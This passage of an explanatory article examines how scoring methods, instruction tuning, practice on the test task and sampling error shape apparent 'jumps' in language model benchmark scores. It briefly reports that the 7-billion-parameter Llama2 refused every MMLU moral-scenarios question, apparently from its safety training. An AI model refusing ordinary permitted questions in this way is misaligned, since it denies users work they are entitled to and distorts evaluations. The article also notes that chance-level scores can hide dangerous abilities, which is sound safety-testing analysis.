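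In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on the same MMLU questions, instructing the models to answer with a single letter. They used a trained classifier to read the written answers because simple text matching had been right only 55% of the time in their tests on survey questions.

| Model | Choices that differ (%) | Accuracy, first token (%) | Accuracy, written answer (%) |
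|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-Chat, 7 billion parameters | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama2-Chat, 13 billion | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Llama2-Chat, 70 billion | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| Mistral-Instruct v0.2, 7 billion | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |

Scoring by the first token underestimates the smaller Llama2 models most, which changes the shape of the curve. Per tenfold increase in parameters, accuracy on written answers rises by about 25 points between the first two sizes and 11 between the last two, so progress slows. With first-token scoring, it rises by about 20 points and then 19. Neither curve has a jump, but a larger share of the first-token gain comes with the largest model. The Mistral model has as many parameters as the smallest Llama2 but almost no gap between the two methods, so here too training matters as much as size.

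A model family whose smaller members resembled Gemma-7b-Inst would be a more dramatic case. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that this model scored 30.2% on MMLU when graded by its first token and 50.8% when graded by its written answers, so a first-token graph would show it barely above chance.

Scoring written answers can also give a lower result than the first-token method. The 7-billion-parameter Llama2 refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, apparently because of its safety training, so it failed the whole subject when its written answers were scored, while the first-token method still recorded choices. Refusals were much more common on a set of opinion survey questions, where their share fell from over 50% in the smallest Llama2 to under 10% in the largest, and the share of mismatched choices fell from 66.2% to 13.3%.

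Adding an example to show the format can bias the first token toward the example's answer. When the prompt for the survey questions contained a dummy question with "Answer: C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama2, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. Dummy examples differ from the solved questions in a normal MMLU prompt, but this result shows that a prompt can shift the first token more than it shifts the final answer.

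### Instruction tuning and model size

If instruction tuning helps only models above a certain size, the resulting jump in scores could be mistaken for a jump in knowledge. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced FLAN, reported the case mentioned earlier, in which tuning harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The team at Google tuned models of several sizes on dozens of tasks and tested them on other kinds of task. Only the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved. The team suggested that learning the tuning tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity.

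Later work made that explanation look too general. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), by Chung, Hou and colleagues, tuned models on more than 1,800 tasks and found gains at sizes from 80 million to 540 billion parameters. Its 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 52.4% on MLU, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 43.9%. These results show that instruction tuning can be useful below 8 billion parameters. Both the models and the tuning data differed from those of the first study, so the comparison doesn't show which difference removed the threshold.

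Measurements from September 2026 show something like the old pattern again, on an unusual task. In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) studied whether parts of language models resemble human brain activity. The models had to complete abstract patterns made of words. In AAABAAA, for example, the next item is B, whichever words stand for A and B. The prompt gave three solved examples and listed four possible words without letters, so the task needs no letter binding. A model earned a point only if the correct word was the most probable next token in its entire vocabulary.

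| Model | Base (%) | Instruction-tuned (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.0 | 39.5 | −11.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5 | 59.5 | −3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.5 | 77.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.5 | 25.0 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.5 | 75.0 | +22.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.5 | 77.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.0 | 87.5 | +33.5 |

Tuning lowered the scores of all three models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and raised the rest. As a result, scores rise by 50 points between 3 and 14 billion parameters for the tuned Qwen models, compared with 23 for the base models. With only 200 trials per model, changes of 3 to 5 points could easily be chance. Much of the large gain from tuning at 72 billion parameters is due to a weak base model, which scored 20 points below the 32-billion-parameter base model. Pinier and colleagues describe the figures as comparisons under one fixed prompt,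 not as effects of size or tuning.

That prompt may have put the tuned models at a disadvantage. Developers tune chat models on conversations in a fixed layout called a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. The main experiment left the template out, so the tuned models received text in a format they had not been tuned on. In a separate test of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, adding the template raised accuracy from 84.5% to 91.0% on patterns made of words, and from 33.5% to 80.5% on patterns made of symbols. The 47-point gain on symbols is as large as many published jumps between model sizes, though the model and task were the same. Whether the template would also improve the small tuned models' accuracy is unknown.

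Listing the options also lowered scores considerably. With no list, the base versions of Llama-3.1 scored 91.5% at 8 billion parameters and 90.0% at 70 billion. With four words to choose from, they scored 62.5% and 68.5%. The smaller model could complete the patterns as well as the larger one, and it scored lower only when the question was multiple-choice.

### Testing obedience separately

A readable reply may not follow the instruction, and one that does may still be wrong. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) therefore measure instructional accuracy, the share of replies that are of the right type, whether or not they are correct. If the instruction is to state a flamingo's typical colour, "green" counts and "a bird" does not. A language model, GPT-5-nano, judges each reply using a written description of the acceptable replies.

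One study tested OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning, on eight short tasks. Most models gave the right type of reply more than half the time on most tasks. That is a modest standard, and two sizes are too few to show where a threshold lies. Both base and tuned models form a compact representation of the instruction as soon as they have read it, but only the tuned models use it to select how the rest of the network handles the question. If that is right, a base model can represent the kind of reply the prompt calls for and still not produce it.

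Another approach is to change the instruction and see whether the answers change with it. Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024), in *Too Big to Fool*, did this with a smaller and a larger instruction-tuned model from each of four families. They added a false hint ("the correct answer is A" when it is B), a true hint, or an instruction to pick a wrong answer on purpose. They compared the probabilities of the letters, so unreadable replies play no part in the results. These are the MMLU scores:

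| Model | Plain question (%) | False hint (%) | True hint (%) | Told to answer wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68 | 14 | 100 | 43 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82 | 58 | 99 | 18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 42 | 2 | 100 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50 | 18 | 99 | 40 |
| Phi-3-mini | 70 | 28 | 99 | 23 |
| Phi-3-medium | 76 | 41 | 98 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 60 | 25 | 99 | 16 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 68 | 35 | 99 | 16 |

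Samsami and colleagues measure the fall in accuracy as a share of the original score. When given a false hint, the smaller Llama lost 79% of its score and the larger one lost 29%. The larger model also lost less in the other three families. The larger models were not simply ignoring hints, since every model used the true hints almost perfectly. The researchers conclude that larger models are better at weighing information in the prompt against their existing knowledge.

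The instruction to answer wrongly is harder to interpret, because a model must know the right answer to avoid it reliably. The earlier accuracy formula can allow for this. With perfect letter binding, it gives a normal score of ¼ + ¾*k*, where *k* is the share of answers the model knows. If the model always obeys, it gets none of the known questions right and a quarter of the others, or ¼(1 − *k*). The difference between the two scores is exactly *k*. A model that obeys on a share *o* of the questions should therefore lose *o* · *k*, which gives

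o = (fall in accuracy) / k.

For the smaller Llama, *k* is (0.68 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.57 and the fall is 0.25, so it followed the instruction about 44% of the time. The larger Llama followed it about 84% of the time. With size, the estimates rise from 78% to 94% in the Phi family, but fall from 94% to 91% in Mistral and from 44% to 30% in Gemma. Even for Llama, the trend depends on the test. On ARC, the larger model still gave the right answer 66% of the time when told not to, compared with 44% for the smaller one. Better instruction-following is therefore a plausible reason for some gains with size, but it doesn't explain them dependably.

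Adding a hint to the prompt can also change the gap between two model sizes. The larger Llama leads the smaller one by 14 points on the plain MMLU questions and by 44 points with a false hint, but trails it by one point with a true hint.

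## Equal practice on the task and what it does to the jump

If a small model scores at chance because it has rarely seen a multiple-choice question, some practice should raise its score. If every model gets the same practice, any remaining differences should come from something other than familiarity with the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave the same practice to 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters.

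Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge about a test while training a model, without training on the test's own questions. Qwen's developers mixed instruction data into the text for their base models, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their training text partly by checking which mixtures produced good benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) goes further and ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard any of this as cheating. But it means that one base model may have had a lot of practice on a test's task and another almost none, and developers seldom publish enough detail to tell which.

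### Newer and older models at equal compute

Technical reports began to mention these practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models at November 2023. They then fitted the hinge described earlier, with one extra term:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r.

*A* is accuracy, *C* is training compute and *r* is the chance level. *c_e* is the emergence point, on the same logarithmic scale as compute, and *α* is the slope beyond it. *N* is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one (not the number of parameters), so *θ* is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute. The formula raises the whole curve by *θ* for newer models and gives both groups the same emergence point, so *θ* is a rough average if practice mainly moves that point.

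Newer models scored 7.3 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. The team then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each test. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the two groups differed by only half a point on either test. The older models had gained far more from the practice, and some rose from chance to more than 10 points above it.

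The same team repeated the comparison with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, and with five harder tests for the base models:

| Models and test | Lead of newer models before practice (points) | Difference after practice, in either direction (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Base, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Base, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Instruction-tuned, MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Instruction-tuned, GSM8K | 15.4 | 2.7 |
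| Base, GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Base, MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Base, BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Base, MMLU-Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Base, MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The 6.3-point lead shows that instruction tuning had not given every chat model enough practice on the task. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that developers of early chat models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat were trying to please users in conversation and paid little attention to benchmarks.

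Newer models kept much of their lead on MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5 after practice. The team had reused the practice data for MMLU and GSM8K, in which most multiple-choice questions have four options, while MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten. When they cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the difference after practice fell to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant. They offer a similar explanation for MATH, whose questions contain much more mathematical notation than the practice problems. That is plausible, but newer models may also be better at hard mathematics.

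The GSM8K result also does not rule out real progress. In a separate analysis, the estimated lead that practice could not explain was 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2, so a true lead of 6 points would still fit the data. The MMLU estimate is much more precise, at −0.4 points with a standard error of 0.9.

### How far the jump moves

To see how practice affects a jump, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested only the older models, at several stages of fine-tuning. At each stage they fitted a hinge function to find the emergence point, and a straight line of accuracy against the logarithm of compute.

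| Test | Practice examples | Emergence point (FLOPs) | R² of the straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 |
| MMLU | 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 |
| MMLU | 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| GSM8K | 16,000 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 64,000 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | 320,000 | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

On MMLU, practice lowered the compute at the emergence point by a factor of 23. The Pythia models all trained on 300 billion tokens, so in that family this is roughly the difference in compute between the 6.9-billion-parameter model and the 410-million-parameter one. Pythia models of every size scored at chance on MMLU without practice, but with it their scores rose with compute much as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did.

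The improvement in R² is largely a result of the lower emergence point. A straight line fits a flat stretch followed by a rise badly, so R² goes up automatically once the emergence point has moved below most of the models. Practice did not remove the threshold altogether. According to the fitted hinge, the two smallest Pythia models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, are still below the emergence point after 64,000 examples.

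The experiment covers only base models. Practice on the task closed the gap between newer and older instruction-tuned models, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not measure how far it moved an emergence point in instruction-tuned models.

### The controls

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked several possible reasons why the gap closes after fine-tuning. They first tried to produce the gap by giving older models one pass through the practice data and comparing them with untouched copies. The practised copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly larger than the leads newer models had held over older ones. When both groups then got further practice, the difference shrank to 0.6 points on each test.

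A classifier trained to tell newer models from older ones by compute and score alone was right 64.6% of the time on MMLU and 73.9% on GSM8K. After the older models had practised the task, its accuracy was about 52% on both, little better than chance. So practice is enough to produce a gap like the one observed, though this doesn't prove that practice gave the newer models their advantage.

Another worry was that the fine-tuning settings happened to suit older models. To test this, the team gave each newer model the learning rate that produced its best MMLU score and kept the older models' settings unchanged. The difference moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

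The most informative control changes the answer format and needs no fine-tuning. Under cloze scoring, which testers often use for ARC and HellaSwag, newer and older models with the same compute did about equally well on both benchmarks. When the team rewrote the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Practice on the MMLU data reduced these leads to 1.4 and 0.9 points. The newer models' lead on MMLU nearly disappeared under cloze scoring. If newer models had mainly memorised leaked test questions, they should have had an advantage in both formats.

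ARC and HellaSwag scores did not jump in the cloze format, but in the letter format both jumped between about 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs, as MMLU did. Switching to the Brier score did not remove the jumps in any of the three letter-format tests. The questions and models were the same throughout, so the letter format must explain much of the jumps.

The last check is harder to interpret. Models trained on both English and Chinese text scored 9.2 points higher on MMLU than those trained mainly on English, and practice removed that lead too. The team counts this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that heavy fine-tuning removes almost any difference between groups of models. It doesn't remove every difference, though, because models with more compute still scored higher after practice.

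### Forecasting a jump from small models

The forecasting method mentioned earlier relies on this shift. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace, Klein and Levine used OpenLLaMA, an open copy of Meta's LLaMA, in sizes of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, with versions saved at different points in training. They measured scale by the loss, *L*, because models of different sizes with the same loss got similar scores, both before and after fine-tuning.

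They first fine-tuned saved versions of the 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of practice data, in some cases only a few hundred examples. For *n* examples, they modelled the score as

score = B + A · max(0, E(n) − L), with E(n) = u · (log n)^a + v.

*E(n)* is the emergence point, the loss at which the jump occurs. More practice raises it, so weaker models, which have a higher loss, can reach it. Fitting all the constants at once, then setting *n* to the small number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt, gives a forecast of where the jump should occur without fine-tuning. For MMLU, the forecast was a loss of 1.855, and tests on the larger models put the true emergence point at 1.814.

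The four tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, in which a model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 nats of the true point. To find out how early the method works, they left out the most advanced of the small models, one at a time:

| Latest versions left out | GSM8K error (nats) | MMLU error | CommonsenseQA error | CoLA error |
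|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 (just failed) | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 2.31 | 0.58 | 1.04 |

Most of the failed forecasts were off by a wide margin. The MMLU models in the study spanned only about 0.7 nats, so an error of 0.66 nats makes a prediction useless as a forecast. By this test, the method could predict a jump from models with 4.3 times less compute for MMLU, 3.9 times less for GSM8K, 2.3 times less for CoLA and 1.9 times less for CommonsenseQA. Snell and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's forecasts, which used models with a thousandth of the compute but were for abilities that had already begun to improve.

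Even a forecast counted as successful could be wrong by a factor about as large as the distance it extrapolates. On a curve that the same team fitted to Llama 2, lowering the loss from 1.75 to 1.65 takes about 2.4 times as many parameters. The actual errors were usually smaller than the limit.

Snell and colleagues also made a hard-to-check forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of them. They estimated that a Llama 2 model would need about 325 billion parameters to get past the emergence point, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Another way of calculating the uncertainty widened the range to 225 to 830 billion.

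### Revealing or teaching

None of this settles whether practice reveals an ability that a small model already had or teaches it a new one. If practice only reveals the ability, the flat part of the original curve was misleading because knowledge was growing all along, whereas if practice teaches it, the small models lacked the ability before they practiced.

Accuracy alone can't separate these cases, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. A hidden ability and a missing one can give the same score at the start, and both scores can rise with practice. They propose measuring how much usable information a model takes in from the practice data:

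EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_final).

Here *ℓᵢ* is the model's loss on practice example *i* just before it trains on that example, and *L_final* is the trained model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models each practise on 1,000 questions and finish with a loss of 0.7. The first has a loss of 4.6 for ten questions because it gives little probability to a letter as the answer, then learns the format and stays at 0.7. It has taken in 10 × (4.6 − 0.7) = 39 nats. The second model's loss falls in a straight line from 1.4 to 0.7 over all 1,000 questions, an average of 0.35 above its final loss, so it has taken in 350 nats. This suggests that practice mostly revealed what the first model could already do, but taught the second model something new.

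*Bits That Count*, which applies this measure to language models, reports that when a model already has an ability, a single example can often unlock a large part of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap that fine-tuning closes.

The MMLU practice data suggests that practice mostly reveals what a model already knows rather than teaching it the subject. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, point out that the data consists largely of reading comprehension questions, where the answer is in the passage. Such questions can teach a model to pick from a list, but hardly any professional law or medicine. The whole set is about 30 million tokens, a ten-thousandth of a Pythia model's pretraining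 data. Cloze scoring, which involves no practice, also removed the gap between newer and older models.

Other results don't fit the simplest version of this account, in which small models only need to be told what kind of answer to give. Solved examples in the prompt should then be enough, but Snell and colleagues found that going from no examples to five did not move the MMLU emergence point. Neither did prefix tuning, which trains a few extra inputs placed before the prompt and leaves the model itself unchanged. Adjusting the model's own weights did move it, even when they restricted the change to rank 1, the simplest kind. The amount of practice is also surprising. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that 6,400 examples only about halved the emergence point, and that it was still falling at 64,000.

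Letter binding would explain both sets of results if small models need thousands of examples to learn it. Practice would then teach them the binding and let them show what they already knew. The MMLU experiment by Snell and colleagues is weaker evidence for this. MMLU has no proper training set, so they used its test questions for practice and its validation questions for testing. The two groups of questions cover the same 57 subjects, so the models could also have learned some of the content from practice.

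The case that practice teaches the model is stronger for mathematics, because the practice problems exercise the skill that GSM8K tests. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by over 16% depending on the collection. The choice of collection should matter much less if practice only revealed what the model could already do.

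Yet the same paper has good evidence that much mathematical ability is hidden. Wang and Heckel trained each model on a single question with its correct answer, then on the test questions without answers, rewarding replies that agreed with the majority of the model's own attempts. Before this practice, fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led the base model by an average of 27 points. Afterwards the lead nearly vanished, though the base model had seen only one correct answer. Only models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed ahead, apparently because they had learned something the base model couldn't learn by itself. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues more generally that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced on its own.

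A larger study is compatible with both readings. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 base and instruction-tuned models equal practice for each of 24 tests (MMLU was not among them). After practice, the average agreement between the tests' rankings of the models rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order. Base models that predicted ordinary text better before practice generally scored higher after it. This could be because practice reveals what a base model already knows, or because a better base model learns more from the same practice.

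A more direct test would be to give small models practice only on the colour questions from earlier, which contain no knowledge worth learning, and measure how far the MMLU emergence point moves. Another would be to compare cloze scores before and after ordinary practice. If practice had taught the models law or medicine, their cloze scores should rise too.

### What the score without practice is good for

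Someone who downloads a model and uses it as it is doesn't benefit from abilities that the model shows only after practice on the task. The ordinary score, measured without that practice, is therefore the right one for that person, provided the test poses questions the way they will. Zhang and colleagues also recommend it for judging a model that is ready for use. Measuring it also takes far less compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 GPU hours to fine-tune their models and only 400 to test them.

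The ordinary score is a poor guide for someone who plans to fine-tune the model, as most users of base models do. On MMLU, equal practice changed the ranks of the 56 models by 4.8 places on average and by as many as 16.

A score at chance is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, which matters most when the ability is dangerous. Donoway and colleagues note that people with little data and computing power may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, whereas teaching it a missing one takes more information. If a small model scores at chance on a multiple-choice test about hazardous chemistry, a safety tester should therefore fine-tune it on harmless questions in the same format and test it again.

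## How many questions it takes to see a jump

A larger model can also outscore a smaller one by luck. A test contains only some of the questions its makers could have written, and a different selection would have raised some models' scores and lowered others'. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises testers to treat the questions as a random sample from an unlimited set of similar ones, and to report how far a model's score might be from its accuracy on the full set.

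Suppose a model would get a share *p* of the supply right. On one randomly drawn question it scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. Its average is *p*, and its variance (the average squared distance from *p*) is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

For *n* independent questions the variances add up to *n* times this. Accuracy is the total divided by *n*, which divides the variance by *n*². The square root of the result is the standard error:

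SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

It is largest at *p* = 0.5, and halving it takes four times as many questions.

| Questions | Example | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 (points) | 95% range for the gap between two equal models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | MMLU's smallest subjects | 5.0 | ±13.9 |
| 200 | the word patterns of Pinier and colleagues | 3.5 | ±9.8 |
| 817 | TruthfulQA | 1.7 | ±4.8 |
| 1,172 | ARC-Challenge | 1.5 | ±4.0 |
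| 14,042 | MMLU | 0.4 | ±1.2 |

The last column is for two equally good models tested on separate sets of questions. Each score has its own error, so the standard error of the gap is √2 times that of a single score, and about 95% of gaps fall within 1.96 standard errors of zero. With 100 questions each, chance alone can put the models nearly 14 points apart.

Gopher's 30-point rise on MMLU is more than 50 standard errors, so the choice of questions cannot explain it. It could explain Gopher's fall in abstract algebra, which amounts to three of the subject's 100 questions.

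The 1.96 rule is unreliable on small test sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% range contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. With very few questions, the rule can fail completely. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model's accuracy were certain. Bowyer et al. recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 84% to 100% in this case.

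### Comparing models on the same questions

Both models usually answer the same questions. If those questions happen to be unusually hard, both scores fall, and subtracting one score from the other cancels this shared effect. Miller therefore recommends working with the difference on each question, which is 1 if only the larger model is right, −1 if only the smaller one is, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a larger model gains 60 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions and loses 30 that the smaller model got right. Its score rises by 30/817, or 3.7 points. Treated as separate samples, with both models near 50%, the scores have a difference with a standard error of 2.5 points. The rise is about 1.5 standard errors, and luck would produce one at least that large in either direction about 14% of the time. The paired calculation needs only the gains *g* and losses *l*:

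SE = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n = √(90 − 1.1) / 817 = 1.15 points.

By this measure the same rise is about 3.2 standard errors. McNemar's test uses the same idea. If the models were equally good, each of the 90 changed answers would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. The exact version of the test, which *Toward Cognitive Supersensing in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026) sets out, gives a probability of about 0.2% for a split at least as uneven as 60 to 30.

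Real models often disagree on more questions than in this example. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, when two models have similar scores, the paired standard error of their difference is about as large as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. At 50% accuracy, two such models would disagree on about a quarter of the questions. On TruthfulQA this would be 204 questions instead of 90, and a net gain of 30 would be only 2.1 standard errors.

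Pairing helps least where the models are guessing. If two models guess independently among four options, their correct answers are uncorrelated, so the paired error is as large as the unpaired one. This makes small changes along the flat part of a curve especially hard to interpret.

Miller also gives a formula for choosing the size of a test in advance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ with a 5% test (one that mistakes luck for a difference 5% of the time), a tester needs

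n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ² ≈ 7.85 · V / δ²

questions, where *V* is the variance of the difference on one question. Miller's example uses *V* = 1/9 and a difference of 3 points, which takes 969 questions. That *V* assumes fractional scores with no randomness in the answers. For right-or-wrong marking, Wang's rule gives *V* = 1/4 at 50% accuracy, and the same 3 points then take about 2,200 questions. A 10-point rise takes about 200, and a 30-point rise only a couple of dozen. Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for the famous jumps on whole tests, but a good one for many small jumps and for jumps in single subjects.

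### When the answers vary too

Chat models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so a model can get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across runs of the same model. The largest were on mathematics competitions with 30 and 40 questions.

If a tester collects *K* answers to each question and averages them, the variance of the score is

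(variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n.

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second part of the variance. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the two parts are 1/12 and 1/6. Sampling four answers per question instead of one halves the total variance, and no number of answers can remove more than two-thirds of it.

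Miller advises against making the model always give its most probable answer, even though this looks like an easier solution. On a true-or-false test, a model that gets one question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time would then always get the first right and the second wrong. This removes the randomness between answers, but in the same example it triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. Choosing the most probable letter on MMLU rounds the model's probabilities in the same way. Miller instead suggests crediting the model with the probability it gives the correct answer, which removes the randomness without rounding.

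Wang measured both parts on real tests and found that the variation between answers was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level if the scores are treated as separate samples. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and averaging answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging does not help on tests scored by letter probabilities, because a repeated run gives essentially the same result.

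None of these calculations includes the variation between training runs, which *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) measured with ten models that differed only in their random seed.

### Jumps found by looking for them

Testing a family of six model sizes on MMLU's 57 subjects gives 285 comparisons between adjacent sizes, five per subject, in which a jump could appear. If no model were better than any other, about 14 of these comparisons would still pass a 5% significance test by chance. If all six models only guessed, and each subject had 100 questions, the largest of the 285 rises would typically be about 17 points.

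The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. Here each comparison would have to pass at 0.0175%, or about 3.75 standard errors instead of 1.96. By Wang's rule, the score on a 100-question subject would have to rise about 19 points, so the correction also hides real improvements. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) instead uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences. It misses fewer real differences than Bonferroni but lets more false ones through.

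Correcting for multiple tests can change a conclusion. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared MMLU results for models playing people of different sex, ethnicity and migrant background. Of 720 paired tests across 18 subjects, 5 were significant, and only 2 remained so after correction. Differences between model sizes can survive correction much better. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about the characters in a text, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 beat the 2-billion-parameter version in 14 of 18 comparisons after a Bonferroni correction, and the 27-billion-parameter version beat the 9-billion one in 12, with the smaller model winning none in either case.

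A researcher can avoid much of the problem by naming the subject and the model size before looking at the scores, or by checking a jump on new questions.

### Errors that extra questions may not remove

The formula for the standard error assumes independent questions. Reading tests often have many questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller's correction adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

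SE² = SE²(independent) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄).

Here *sᵢ* and *sⱼ* are the scores on two different questions from one group, and *s̄* is the average score. The sum is positive if a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together. For Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test, the corrected error was 3.05 times as large as the simple one. The test's 9,622 questions on 588 passages therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent questions would. On RACE-h, the reading test on which Gopher's score also jumped, the corrected error was only 1.10 times as large as the simple one. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the corrected errors were too small when there was little data.

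Prompt wording is a further source of variation, and adding questions does not reduce it. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats the prompt as another random choice. In simplified form,

variance of the score ≈ V(questions)/n + V(prompts)/k,

where *k* is the number of prompts the tester averages over. Suppose scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points. On 100 questions this raises the standard error only from 5.0 to 5.4 points, but on all of MMLU it raises it from 0.4 to 2.0. Averaging over four prompts brings the MMLU figure down to 1.1.

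The size of this effect varies widely. Messing's four prompts gave MMLU scores between 83.9% and 85.3%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study in which small format changes moved Llama-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 points on one task, while the median spread for GPT-3.5 was 6.4 points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the character that separates the solved examples.

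For jumps, the important question is whether a prompt affects neighbouring model sizes differently. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the prompts of six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, ARC and TruthfulQA, without changing the correct answers. They added typing errors, paraphrased the questions, inserted extra context, or padded the prompt with spaces, quotation marks and line breaks. Their results, averaged over the six tests, include:

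| Model | Range within a type of change, average (points) | Largest fall from padding (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12.7 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 6.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 6.7 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 |

If every Qwen3 model were given its worst padding, the 8-billion-parameter model would lose 9 points relative to the 4-billion one, and the gain from 8 to 32 billion would grow by 11 points. A family that improves steadily could then appear to stall and then jump. The worst padding may differ from model to model, so one fixed prompt would probably have a smaller effect. Still, Romanou and colleagues found that a single prompt change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases. A jump that appears under several prompts is much better evidence than one measured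 precisely under a single prompt.

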